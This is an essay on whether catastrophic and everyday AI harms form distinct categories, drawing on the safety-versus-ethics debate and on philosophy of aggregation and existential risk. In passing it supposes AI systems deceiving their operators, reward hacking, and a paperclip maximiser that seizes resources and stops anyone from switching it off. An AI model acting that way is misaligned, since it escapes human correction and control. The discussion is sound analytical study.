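# Whether catastrophic and everyday AI harms form separable categories

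## What it would mean for the two kinds of harm to be separable

People who study, build or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) commonly sort its harms into two kinds. One is catastrophe, such as an epidemic engineered with AI's help or a future in which people have lost control of the AI systems that run their affairs. The other is the harm AI already does in ordinary use, such as unfairly refusing people loans, giving them false medical advice or insulting them. Research communities, company teams and statutes have formed around this division. Researchers disagree about whether the two kinds are separate, partly because "separate" can mean at least four different things.

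### Catastrophic, existential, everyday and content harm

Catastrophic harm is harm on the scale of mass death, the collapse of major institutions or a lasting loss of human control. A clear example is an engineered pandemic, in which a small group uses an AI system to help design a pathogen and releases it, killing millions. Writers put the threshold in different places. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, calls a risk catastrophic if it affects about a tenth of the world's population and recovery remains possible. This threshold counts everyone affected, so it is much looser than one that counts only deaths. The 1918 influenza, one of the chapter's examples, killed 50 to 100 million people, well under a tenth of the world's population at the time, and the chapter's list of possible AI catastrophes includes mass unemployment.

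Existential risk is the possibility of human extinction, or of a decline in humanity's prospects from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, takes this definition from the philosopher Toby Ord. A plague that killed a tenth of humanity and left the rest to rebuild would be catastrophic but not existential, while an AI system that escaped control and killed everyone would be both. Some confusion arises because ethics researchers also call a risk existential when it threatens the existence of a particular person or community.

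Everyday harm is harm that present AI systems do to people in ordinary use, such as when a bank's scoring model turns down a creditworthy applicant because of her neighbourhood, or when a bad face-recognition match leads to a wrongful arrest. Content harm is the part of everyday harm that comes from what a system says or shows. A clear example is a chatbot that answers a customer with a racial slur. The bank's model harms the applicant by denying her a loan rather than by showing her anything offensive, so the refusal is not content harm.

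Comparing "existential risk" with "everyday harm" means comparing something that might happen with something that is already happening. According to Kasirzadeh, writers usually distinguish existential from "social" risks by scope (how much of the world they affect) and severity (whether the world can recover), and have paid much less attention to how the two kinds of risk are related.

### How the division arose

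Each of the two categories has its own research community. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more intelligent than people might pursue goals that destroy them. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned this worry into an engineering agenda, with problems such as reward hacking, where a system earns its score in a way its designers never intended. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, supplied much of the moral argument for making extinction risk the priority.

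AI ethics, by contrast, grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Its researchers ask whether data and models are biased, who is responsible for an automated decision, and whether the people affected can find out why it went against them. Faced with the bank's scoring model, a safety researcher would tend to look for a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher would tend to see an old inequality that the bank has now automated.

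The AI ethics and AI safety communities were on poor terms before the public noticed. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) recalls a talk that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave in November 2022, soon after he began working on safety at OpenAI. Aaronson admitted that months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were near synonyms, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other".

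The quarrel became public in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter warned of propaganda and the automation of jobs as well as the loss of control of civilisation, and its first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. They rejected the letter in the DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, which described the harms of AI as "real and present" and blamed the people and corporations that deploy automated systems.

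In May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to speak about the dangers of AI. He told PBS that others were already discussing fake news, bias and unemployment, and that he wanted to talk about "a different risk", superintelligent machines taking over. In a CNN interview that Kasirzadeh cites, he said Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Fortune (2023) quoted Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher who had lost her job at Google in the aftermath of Gebru's departure. She thought Hinton was skipping over discrimination, hate language and nonconsensual pornography to worry about "something farther off".

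Later that month hundreds of researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June, Nature responded with an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial argued that talk of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to race to build it, which benefits technology firms, and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of regulation. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) described the editorial as an attempt to push existential risk aside or into the distant future. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) argued that worrying about doomsday was no reason to stop talking about present harms.

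Roytburg and Miller find two underlying complaints. Ethics researchers say that focusing on unlikely disasters takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is hurting now. Engineers reply that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are hard to turn into changes to a model or its training. These complaints are about resources and tractability, not about what kinds of harm there are.

### "Real safety" and "mere content harms"

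Both sides use the word "real" for their own concerns. In the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender applied it to wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, and called the potential to wipe out humanity "imagined". Some people in the safety community instead reserve "real safety" for work against extinction or loss of control. They think a filter that stops a chatbot from swearing addresses only content harms, and that a company advertising it as "AI safety" makes the term less meaningful.

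For most of the preceding decade, according to Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (2024), "AI safety" colloquially referred to a small group worried about catastrophe. When a committee that advises the White House discussed widening the term, one attendee worried that the change would group content moderation, which is politically contested, with preventing bioweapons, which is not, and that "AI safety" would come to mean "woke AI". Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* describes an older, rival usage from conventional safety science, in which safety means keeping the risks of a technology in normal operation below an acceptable level. Under that definition, a biased lending model is a safety problem.

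Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, reject the narrow usage of "safety" because it implies that biased policing is not a safety issue for the people subjected to it. They also object to "near term" and "long term", since bias will be around for the foreseeable future and failures of control may do serious harm within a decade. Phrases like "real" safety and "serious" ethics seem only to classify harms, but they also rank them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, treat the argument over who does "real" safety or "serious" ethics as boundary work, meaning the way a community polices its own legitimacy.

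Bristow and colleagues also doubt that there are two camps. Views on AI vary along many axes, and plenty of people hold combinations that fit neither stereotype. The underlying difference between the stereotypes is arguably how likely people think AI is to escape control. Two people could disagree completely about that and still agree on which harms belong in which category.

### Four senses of "separable"

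Fire and flood, for example, are separable in two senses. They are separable *by definition* because a stated test places every case in exactly one category, and an insurance assessor can nearly always tell fire damage from flood damage. They are also separable *by remedy* because measures against one, such as sprinklers or levees, do little to prevent the other.

Two kinds of harm are separable *by cause* only if neither produces the other and they do not arise from the same source. Fire and flood damage meet neither condition. Floodwater can short out a house's wiring and start a fire, and a single storm can bring both lightning that sets a barn alight and rain that makes a river overflow. Two kinds of harm are separable *by institution* if different people, rules and budgets deal with each. Whether this is true of fire and flood damage varies from town to town. The same fire brigade may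 respond to both, while insurers sell separate policies.

Whether catastrophic and everyday AI harms are separable may depend on whether we compare their definitions, causes or remedies. A definition could sort them perfectly even if one flaw in a model's training led it both to produce a slur and to help with a pathogen. Harms with the same cause may also need different remedies. A storm can cause both fire and flood, for example, but people can't stop the storm, so they protect themselves from each separately.

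Proposals to separate the two kinds of AI harm by definition mostly use scale or reversibility. Whether the two have separate causes depends a good deal on how a catastrophe would happen. Kasirzadeh contrasts a *decisive* pathway, in which one abrupt event ends or cripples humanity, with an *accumulative* one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until some shock makes it collapse. On the accumulative pathway, everyday harms are part of the cause of the catastrophe. Separability by remedy is a matter of degree, since a remedy for one kind of harm may do more or less to reduce the other. One would want to know, for instance, whether training a chatbot to refuse abusive requests also makes it refuse a request for a pathogen's recipe.

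People can separate the two kinds of harm institutionally just by deciding to. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that the institute would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which other programmes in his department would handle. The serious risks he assigned to it included chemical and biological weapons, but also fraud and child sexual abuse, which people already commit using current systems, so his division does not quite match the one between catastrophic and everyday harms. The United States reorganised its own institute too. In its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the institute's place and complained of past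 "censorship".

In a milder version among researchers, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call compartmentalized coexistence, one group works on fairness, another on alignment (getting a system to do what people want), and nobody asks how these problems interact. This division of labour may work well or badly, but its existence does not show whether the harms have separate causes.

### Four harms on the line

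Mass persuasion is the use of AI to shift the beliefs or behaviour of very many people. Each message reaches one reader and has perhaps a tiny effect, so it looks like an everyday harm, but together the messages could swing an election or cause a democracy to fail. Grey and Segerie list mass persuasion in both categories, with targeted misinformation among their local risks and the failure of democratic institutions under sustained disinformation among their catastrophic ones.

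Epistemic degradation is a decline in the ability of people and institutions to tell what is true and to correct mistakes. It builds up from ordinary falsehoods and kills nobody directly, but a society that cannot correct its mistakes may handle every other danger worse. Writers from both communities worry about it. Hanna and Bender describe synthetic text as a pollutant that makes trustworthy sources harder to find and to trust, and Grey and Segerie count "epistemic erosion" among the slow risks to society as a whole.

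Biased automated decisions at scale are a central concern of AI ethics. Each refusal of a job, loan or benefit affects one household, and an appeal can in principle reverse it. But an agency or industry that relies on one model repeats the same error on everyone it misjudges, possibly for years. If such a system were used everywhere, the harm might count as catastrophic under a threshold based on the number of people affected, but probably not under one based on deaths.

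Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in the work that gave them that influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen without a takeover or a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Firms replace staff because their competitors have, and governments come to rely on taxes from AI profits instead of their citizens' labour, which gives them less reason to heed those citizens. Each step resembles ordinary economic change, and people might even grow richer along the way, but Kulveit and colleagues think the end state could be irreversible and could plausibly lead to extinction.

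### Which evidence bears on which sense

No single kind of study can settle whether the harms are separable in all four senses. Evidence about cause is also uneven, because researchers can observe everyday harms directly, but nobody has yet observed an AI catastrophe on the scale defined above. Beliefs about what would cause one rest on models, analogies and small experiments.

| Kind of evidence | Sense it bears on | Main limit |
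|---|---|---|
| Conceptual argument | Definition | Can expose a faulty test, but not how often hard cases occur |
| Causal models | Cause | Show that a route is possible under stated assumptions, not how likely it is |
| Laws and company frameworks | Definition, institution | Record where authorities drew a line, not whether the harms respect it |
| Studies of the research literature | Institution | Show who works with whom, not how the harms are connected |
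| Experiments | Cause, remedy | Cover short periods and few people or models |
| Case histories | Cause, remedy | Follow one chain of events closely, usually one that went badly |
| Observation of systems in use | Cause | Measures present harm; any step to catastrophe is inference |
| Surveys | Institution | Report what people believe and would support, not what is true of the harms |

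## Conceptual arguments for and against a boundary

Defining catastrophic and everyday harms as separate categories requires a stated test, which much of the debate lacks. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found loose use of terms on both sides. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who warns of catastrophe, appears to use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as synonyms in one article. Joy Buolamwini, who criticises the focus on existential risk, moves from lethal weapons to individual deaths to structural violence without distinguishing them. People who do state a test usually use one of six criteria: how severe the harm is for each victim, how many victims there are, how fast it happens, how far off it is, how good the evidence for it is, or whether it is reversible.

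### Six candidate tests

Severity is perhaps the most intuitive test. It counts a harm as catastrophic if it kills people or ruins their lives, and as everyday if they can recover. The test has some merit, since death rules out everything else a person might have done, while someone insulted by a chatbot can carry on with her day. But if a hospital's AI system misreads a scan and one patient goes untreated and dies, the test counts that harm as catastrophic, though almost everyone would call it everyday.

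Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks into six categories by whether they are "endurable" or "terminal" for those affected and whether their scope is personal, local or global. Death, permanent severe brain injury and a life sentence are terminal personal risks. Genocide is a terminal local risk, and a major worldwide recession is global but endurable. Only risks that are both global and terminal count as existential.

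People can check the result of a test based on the number of victims. Such a test also reflects whether help is available, because the victims of a local disaster can get it from outside and the victims of a worldwide one mostly can't. But the threshold is hard to choose. Grey and Segerie's threshold, a tenth of the world's population, comes to roughly 800 million people affected, while *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives "several million fatalities" or severe disruption of the global order as examples of catastrophic harm. A faulty update that wasted an hour for each of a billion phone users would pass the first threshold. Killing an entire people of fifty thousand would fall short of both numbers, which is one reason critics say the line depends on whose harm counts.

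Others draw the boundary by speed. Toby Ord takes a catastrophe, in the usual sense of the word, to be a "single decisive event", and Kasirzadeh quotes him as typical of the conventional view. Speed affects what people can do about a harm. Courts, journalists and voters have time to notice one that builds up over twenty years, but an engineered pathogen may leave them a few weeks. OpenAI uses a related test, whether a harm is "instantaneous or irremediable". But gradual disempowerment is slow by definition and could be permanent, so a test based on speed alone would class it with everyday harms such as insults and overcharging.

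For Ord and Bostrom, an existential catastrophe has to be decisive, but it can happen slowly. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, collects passages in which Ord dates a slow disaster such as climate change from its point of no return, even if the suffering comes much later. He would also count an irrevocable decision to give up technological progress, even though nothing would visibly go wrong. Bostrom's list likewise includes "whimpers", in which an advanced civilisation gradually but irrevocably loses what people value.

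Whether a change looks like one event also depends on the length of the period one examines. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) considers a definition on which an existential catastrophe happens between two dates if the expected value of humanity's future (the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities) falls by a large fraction between them. Suppose "a large fraction" means half, and the expected value falls by 5% a year. Then every fourteen-year period contains a catastrophe, since 0.95^14 is about 0.49, even though no single year does.

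The labels "near-term" and "long-term" imply that harms can be sorted by how far away they are. This distinction has some practical use because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), researchers can test remedies on systems that already exist, and technical work on those systems is easier to do and to assess. But a harm's category can change when forecasts do. Häggström recalls that the most respected analysis of 2020 put the median date for transformative AI three decades away, and that by 2024 estimates were often under ten years. Loss of control would have moved towards the near-term category over those four years, though the harm itself had not changed. A harm can also be urgent without being the most serious. Häggström quotes Hinton, who ranked bias below a machine takeover, as saying that people still needed to confront bias urgently.

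Finally, some people sort harms by evidence, treating everyday harms as documented and catastrophes as conjecture. Requiring evidence stops people from giving unlimited attention to imagined disasters. This responds to an old worry about Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal damnation gives people reason to believe in God. In a 2016 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Steve Fuller compared reasoning about existential risk to the wager, because the size of the imagined disaster makes up psychologically for its improbability.

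The quality of the evidence depends on what people know, though, and it can change while the harm stays the same. Before the first atomic test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which physicists now know was impossible. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk at the time, because the people in charge had to act on what they knew. Small probabilities also add up. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines nuclear engineers who ignore any chance of catastrophe of one in a million or less. If there were a hundred reactors, each with a hundred components that carried a one-in-a-million risk every day, operators would run that risk a million times in a hundred days, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%.

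Reversibility is the most promising of the six. A reversibility test has to specify whose recovery matters, because nobody can recall a leaked intimate photograph from the internet, yet the leak is still an everyday harm. Testing whether humanity as a whole can recover works reasonably well in principle. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses this version, under which even civilisation-scale harm may fall short of existential if people survive, enough of civilisation's capacity remains or can return, and people keep or can regain meaningful agency.

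But reversibility separates existential harm from all other harm, so it groups a pandemic that killed 500 million people and left the rest to rebuild with a chatbot's rude reply. Bostrom accepts this implication. He classes a conventional world war and a ten-year Nazi-style Reich as endurable, though he adds that endurable does not mean acceptable. Most people who contrast catastrophes with everyday harms want the pandemic counted as a catastrophe.

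The test is also hard to apply at the time. Greaves imagines an AI-assisted totalitarian takeover that looks permanent. Someone judging it shortly afterwards could not be certain that it was. If the regime fell after thirty years, the takeover would not have been an existential catastrophe under a definition based only on what actually happens. Greaves calls that definition reasonable, but she leans towards one based on expected value for a different reason. Under the first definition, helping someone across the road could count as an existential catastrophe if it happened to lead, by an utterly unpredictable route, to such a takeover a century later. Applying the test also requires deciding how long humanity gets to recover and how to classify permanent but partial losses. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* puts such losses in a separate category, "non-existential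 trajectory changes".

### Harms that leave no second chance

The best argument for some boundary comes from irreversibility. Near the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was bigger than the difference between peace and the first war, because the surviving 1% could eventually rebuild and civilisation might last far longer than it has so far. He expected most readers to disagree.

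Parfit's comparison is about how much humanity would lose. Bostrom adds an argument about how people learn to manage risks. They learned to manage car accidents, industrial disasters like Bhopal and epidemics by trial and error. Survivors worked out what had gone wrong and changed what they did. Nobody could do this after extinction, and survivors under a permanent dictatorship would lack the power to change anything. In *The Precipice*, Ord also concludes that existential risks require foresight and institutions that never fail. If this is right, the harms differ in remedy as well as by definition. A regulator can reasonably let lenders try a scoring model and then correct it when complaints come in, but nobody can treat the first uncontrollable AI system that way.

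Bostrom thinks another reason ordinary institutions would handle existential risks badly is that reducing them is a global public good. Everyone benefits whether or not they paid for it, so each country and company has some reason to leave the cost to others. If he is right, even people who fully believe in the risk will underinvest in reducing it.

One objection is that all this depends on disputed values. *Democratising Risk* traces the original approach to existential risk to three beliefs: transhumanism (that technology could allow more fulfilling, posthuman ways of living), total utilitarianism (that the best world has the greatest sum of wellbeing) and strong longtermism (that the far future matters overwhelmingly in decisions today). Greaves herself lists views on which human extinction would not be enormously bad. Some philosophers doubt that failing to create future people harms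 anyone, others care much more about preventing suffering than about adding happiness, and a few think animals would be better off without humans.

This objection seriously weakens Parfit's comparison, which depends on the lost future being worth a great deal. It weakens the point about trial and error less, because someone who cared only about the eight billion people now alive would still have to prevent their deaths on the first attempt. Greaves also notes that people who doubt that extinction is bad probably still want a category for something like a technologically enabled world dictatorship.

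Fuller objects more directly, arguing that humans are neither powerful enough to build a weapon that could annihilate all of humanity nor too weak to recover from errors in the normal course of science and technology. If he is right, the category of existential harm might be well defined but empty. The historical record so far is consistent with his optimism but gives it little support, because a species that failed to recover would leave nobody to keep records. Bostrom's argument also requires only that nobody can rule out the danger.

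People may also be able to learn about existential harms from smaller precedents. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that smaller meteor impacts help scientists estimate the risk of a large one, though he thinks most serious existential risks have no such precedent. Catching an AI system deceiving its operators might provide a similar warning. An accumulative pathway would presumably provide many such warnings, since the collapse would follow years of lesser harms.

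In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives a reason to expect fewer useful warnings than that. Over decades of deregulation before the financial crisis, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so nothing failed badly enough to prompt stricter rules until the whole system had become fragile. People could have learned from the falling reserves only by measuring them, and central banks made stress tests an important tool only after the crisis. Her example weakens the claim that slow harms are safe to manage by trial and error, so in that respect they may need the same foresight as sudden ones.

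### Adding up small harms

If a billion phone users each lose an hour, none of them suffers much, but the total is large. An eighty-year life contains about 700,000 hours (80 × 365.25 × 24 = 701,280), so a billion hours equal roughly 1,400 whole lives, or about 2,100 counting only sixteen waking hours a day.

Even someone who takes this exchange rate literally should hesitate to call the lost hour a catastrophe, because a threshold of three million deaths is about two thousand times higher. But if the same billion people lost an hour every week for forty years, perhaps dealing with automated customer service, each would lose 2,080 hours, and the total would equal nearly three million lives.

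Philosophers disagree about whether sums like these matter morally. In *Comparing Harms* (1997), Alastair Norcross argued that enough headaches can outweigh a death. He pointed out that a lower national speed limit would save lives, but most people think it permissible to keep the higher limit for the convenience of driving faster. On his view, enough lost hours could be as bad as a massacre, although he need not accept that an hour wasted on the phone is as bad as an hour cut from a life.

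T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), refused to add in this way. He imagined a worker named Jones receiving painful electric shocks in a television station's transmitter room during a World Cup match. Rescuing him at once would interrupt the broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thought the station should rescue him however many people were watching, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his. By the same reasoning, the lost hour would not become a catastrophe even if a trillion people lost it.

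Larry Temkin, in *Rethinking the Good* (2012), showed how hard it is to hold a position between these. Most people would rather one person suffered an intense pain than that many people suffered one only slightly less intense. Repeating the comparison, each time with a slightly milder pain and many more victims, eventually leads from torture to mosquito bites. Yet hardly anyone believes that mosquito bites, however many, could be worse than torture. Temkin took seriously the possibility that "worse than" is not transitive, so that A can be worse than B and B worse than C without A being worse than C. If he is right, there may be no single scale of badness on which to mark a line for catastrophe.

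Parfit's best-known case begins in what he calls the Bad Old Days, when each of a thousand torturers has one victim and turns a switch a thousand times. Each turn makes an imperceptible difference to the pain, but a thousand turns make it severe. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand victims' machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit calls these men the Harmless Torturers and thinks they act just as wrongly as they used to.

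Parfit offers two explanations of why the torturers act wrongly. One is that each torturer adds a tiny amount of pain to each of a thousand people, which adds up to a great deal. The other is that each belongs to a group whose members together cause great suffering and know it. Parfit prefers to rely on the second because of a variant in which a single torturer finds the victims already in pain from natural causes and presses his button once, with the same effect as any one of the thousand had. Parfit is inclined to think this man acts wrongly, but many people disagree, and the group explanation avoids that dispute. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* finds that self-defence depends on context in a similar way, because what others are doing can affect whether the victims' defenders may kill someone who would inflict a tiny harm on each of many people.

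Each of the torturers' victims ends up in severe pain, so Scanlon could condemn the torturers without adding up harms across people. No phone user loses more than an hour. Gradual disempowerment resembles the torturers' case. Each firm that replaces its staff imperceptibly reduces every citizen's influence, and together the firms might remove nearly all of it, which would give each citizen a serious complaint. A job applicant also has a serious complaint if twenty employers reject her because they all use the same biased model. Those who refuse to add small harms across people can therefore count both cases as grave, but they would have to dismiss a harm that stayed small for each person affected.

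Parfit thinks small harms to many people should be added together. In his Commuter's Dilemma, a driver who takes the car instead of the bus might delay a thousand others by two seconds each. He thinks people should weigh the total delay, about 33 minutes, against the time the driver saves. Shrader-Frechette (1987) replied that probabilistic risk assessment accounts for supposedly imperceptible effects on many people better than Parfit's framework does. Risk assessors routinely multiply a small individual risk by the number of people exposed to it. This makes the total easy to calculate, but someone who agrees with Scanlon would still ask why the total matters morally.

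### Twilight and clusters

Parfit's switches are a version of the ancient paradox of the heap. Removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, so it seems that a heap should survive the removal of every grain. Likewise, one more victim never turns an everyday harm into a catastrophe, so the same reasoning would show that no AI harm is catastrophic. The reasoning must be flawed. Noon is day and midnight is night, even though nobody can name the minute at which day becomes night. An engineered plague and a rude reply differ just as clearly, despite the cases in between.

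Writers on existential risk mostly openly accept that their definitions are vague. Ord deliberately leaves his threshold vague. Greaves defines an existential catastrophe as the loss of a large fraction of the future's expected value, and says the fraction might be 90%, but that 50% would also be reasonable. She considers this looseness a merit because the concept itself is vague.

The twilight analogy only partly resolves the difficulty with the four borderline harms, because twilight is intermediate on a single scale, the amount of light. Gradual disempowerment would be about as irreversible as anything could be, but it is also slow and made up of ordinary business decisions. The tests therefore give conflicting results, and making any one of them more precise would not help. The table gives rough scores, with two clear cases for comparison.

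| Harm | Grave for each victim | Very many victims | Irreversible for humanity | Sudden | Mostly in the future | Thin evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One biased loan refusal | Rarely | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Mass persuasion | No | Yes | Possibly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Epistemic degradation | No | Yes | Possibly | No | Partly | Partly |
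| Biased decisions at scale | Often | Yes | Unlikely | No | No | No |
| Gradual disempowerment | Eventually | Yes | Possibly | No | Yes | Yes |

A defender of the boundary could reply that many legitimate categories have no single test for membership. Birds typically have feathers and beaks, lay eggs and fly, but a penguin that can't fly is still a bird because it has the other features. On this view, a category is a cluster of features that usually occur together, and a member can lack one or two. Bostrom describes existential risks in roughly this way, as sharing "a cluster of features" that make ordinary risk management ineffective.

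A cluster is more than a list only if something explains why its features occur together, as common ancestry does for birds. Some of the features here are plausibly linked. Scale and irreversibility should tend to go together, because the more people a disaster strikes at once, the fewer are left outside to help with recovery. A harm that nobody has experienced will also have little evidence behind it. Speed is less closely linked to the other features. In the table, the loan refusal is sudden and gradual disempowerment is not, so a cluster meant to include disempowerment should probably leave out speed.

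A bigger weakness is that the supposed cluster comes from invented scenarios, since nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. Biologists, by contrast, can look at thousands of bird species to see which features occur together. People tend to imagine catastrophes that are sudden, deadly and worldwide all at once, so these features may go together in the scenarios because the writers combined them.

### Drawing a line because it is useful

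A boundary between catastrophic and everyday AI harms can be useful even if no natural one exists. Doctors diagnose high blood pressure above a certain reading, although the danger rises smoothly, because they need a rule about whom to treat. Even Kasirzadeh, who wants more attention to how existential and social risks are related, grants that the usual line between them is "pragmatically insightful". A company might need such a line to decide which models require extra protection against theft, and a government might need one, which could be different, to decide when emergency powers are justified.

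Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that the boundary should be judged by its usefulness, but argue that it is not useful. Their method is conceptual engineering, which here means asking what concept of AI safety people ought to have instead of analysing the one they do have. They propose that AI safety should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. They compare this conception with a narrower one, limited to catastrophic harms from future systems, on how well each explains what unites the field and how well each helps to reduce harm.

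They note that most technical safety work consists of experiments on present models and has no special connection to catastrophe. A language model's hate speech and its instructions for making a bomb both come from the text it learned from. They also describe many catastrophic risks as "scaled up" versions of social harms that researchers already study, such as damage to democratic processes. These are good reasons for researchers on catastrophic and everyday harms to read each other's work, but weaker reasons to put the harms in one category. Two harms can share a cause and still differ in kind, as fire and flood do. Scale may also be what matters, since a country can recover from one manipulated election but perhaps not from the permanent loss of honest elections.

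Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument about reducing harm compares imagined research communities. One sets priorities purely by how much each project is expected to reduce harm. Another considers only projects against future catastrophes, so useful work on bias or privacy automatically gets lower priority, as do the experts in those areas. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that the narrow conception makes researchers on present systems justify their work by its relevance to future ones, and lets companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. Some worry that catastrophic risks would lose out in a merged field. They reply that work on those risks would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it deserved to, though they suspect it does not deserve special priority.

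The comparison is somewhat lopsided because a community that ranks every project correctly will always do at least as well as one that ranks them under any restriction. Real funders can't measure the expected benefit of each project, and Bostrom's point about public goods suggests they will spend too little on risks whose reduction benefits everyone. A separate budget for catastrophic risk might partly correct that error, though crudely. It wouldn't require separate conferences or company teams, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini also want to end.

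Vredenburgh describes another drawback of judging each case on its merits. Under the precautionary principle, very roughly, decision-makers should avoid policies that are sufficiently likely to cause very serious harm. Drawing on the philosopher Johanna Thoma, she points out that developing or deploying a slightly more advanced system may add very little risk and offer substantial benefits, so the principle would probably support going ahead each time. Applied to all such decisions together, it would probably support caution. Because the threshold is vague, even someone who knows it is near has no particular reason to refuse the next system.

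A category of catastrophic harm could help if it made officials add up the risk over the whole series of deployments. But neither the precautionary principle nor the definition of a catastrophe specifies how many decisions to consider at once, so officials have to choose. Given how politicians have handled climate change, Vredenburgh is pessimistic that they will take a wide enough view to ban powerful AI systems.

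## Models of how everyday harms could build up to catastrophe

Adding up the risk from a long series of small decisions makes sense only if small harms can build into something much worse. So far, researchers have addressed this causal question with models, which use scenarios, diagrams and equations to trace how damage might spread. The models differ mainly on whether societies would repair the damage as fast as AI systems caused it.

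### Everyday harms as risk factors

The most modest claim is that everyday harms make catastrophe more likely. Toby Ord calls something an existential risk factor if it raises the chance of an existential catastrophe, or leaves people less able to respond to one, even if it isn't an existential risk itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might leave most of humanity alive but push governments to build and use worse weapons. Ord took the idea partly from public health, where researchers estimate how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked, although smoking is not a disease. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, and thinks removing the prospect of great-power war might cut it by as much as a tenth, or 1.7 percentage points. These figures are one philosopher's guesses, but if they are roughly right, the prospect of great-power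 war adds more existential risk than all natural dangers combined, including asteroids and supervolcanoes.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) applied the idea in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* to AI systems well short of human-level intelligence, including those already in use. Much of their argument concerns power. If Americans believe they are in an AI arms race with China, their government may neglect safety and cooperate less on other dangers, even if they are wrong about the race. Surveillance gives states more power over citizens, while large technology companies have become hard for states to regulate. When Australia proposed in February 2021 to make platforms pay for the news they distribute, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country.

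Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not estimate how large any of these effects is. They also largely leave aside the ways AI could reduce existential risk, so they don't claim to know the net effect. If the size of an effect doesn't matter, it is fairly easy for something to count as a risk factor. Influenza and bad roads would count if they made a government slightly less competent, but people don't therefore treat road repair and nuclear disarmament as the same subject.

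### The decisive and accumulative pathways

Everyday harms play a larger part in causing catastrophe on Kasirzadeh's accumulative pathway than on the decisive pathway. The standard illustration of the decisive pathway is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips. It acquires computing power, which makes it more capable, and uses its new capabilities to acquire factories and energy and to stop anyone from switching it off. Each round makes the next easier, and the system can reach every part of the world economy. This kind of catastrophe doesn't require any earlier everyday harm, so it would make little difference whether banks had treated borrowers fairly in the preceding years.

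The accumulative pathway involves many AI systems, none of which could end civilisation alone. It starts with local disturbances, such as a fault in a model on which other automated systems rely. A disturbance spreads through the connections between systems, much as the failure of one power station can bring down a grid. It grows, for example, when one system uses another's mistake as data, or when a government watches people more closely, they resist, and it responds with more surveillance. Disturbances from different sources amplify one another, and society gradually loses its capacity to correct them. Eventually society is so close to a threshold that a modest shock can set off failures from which it never recovers.

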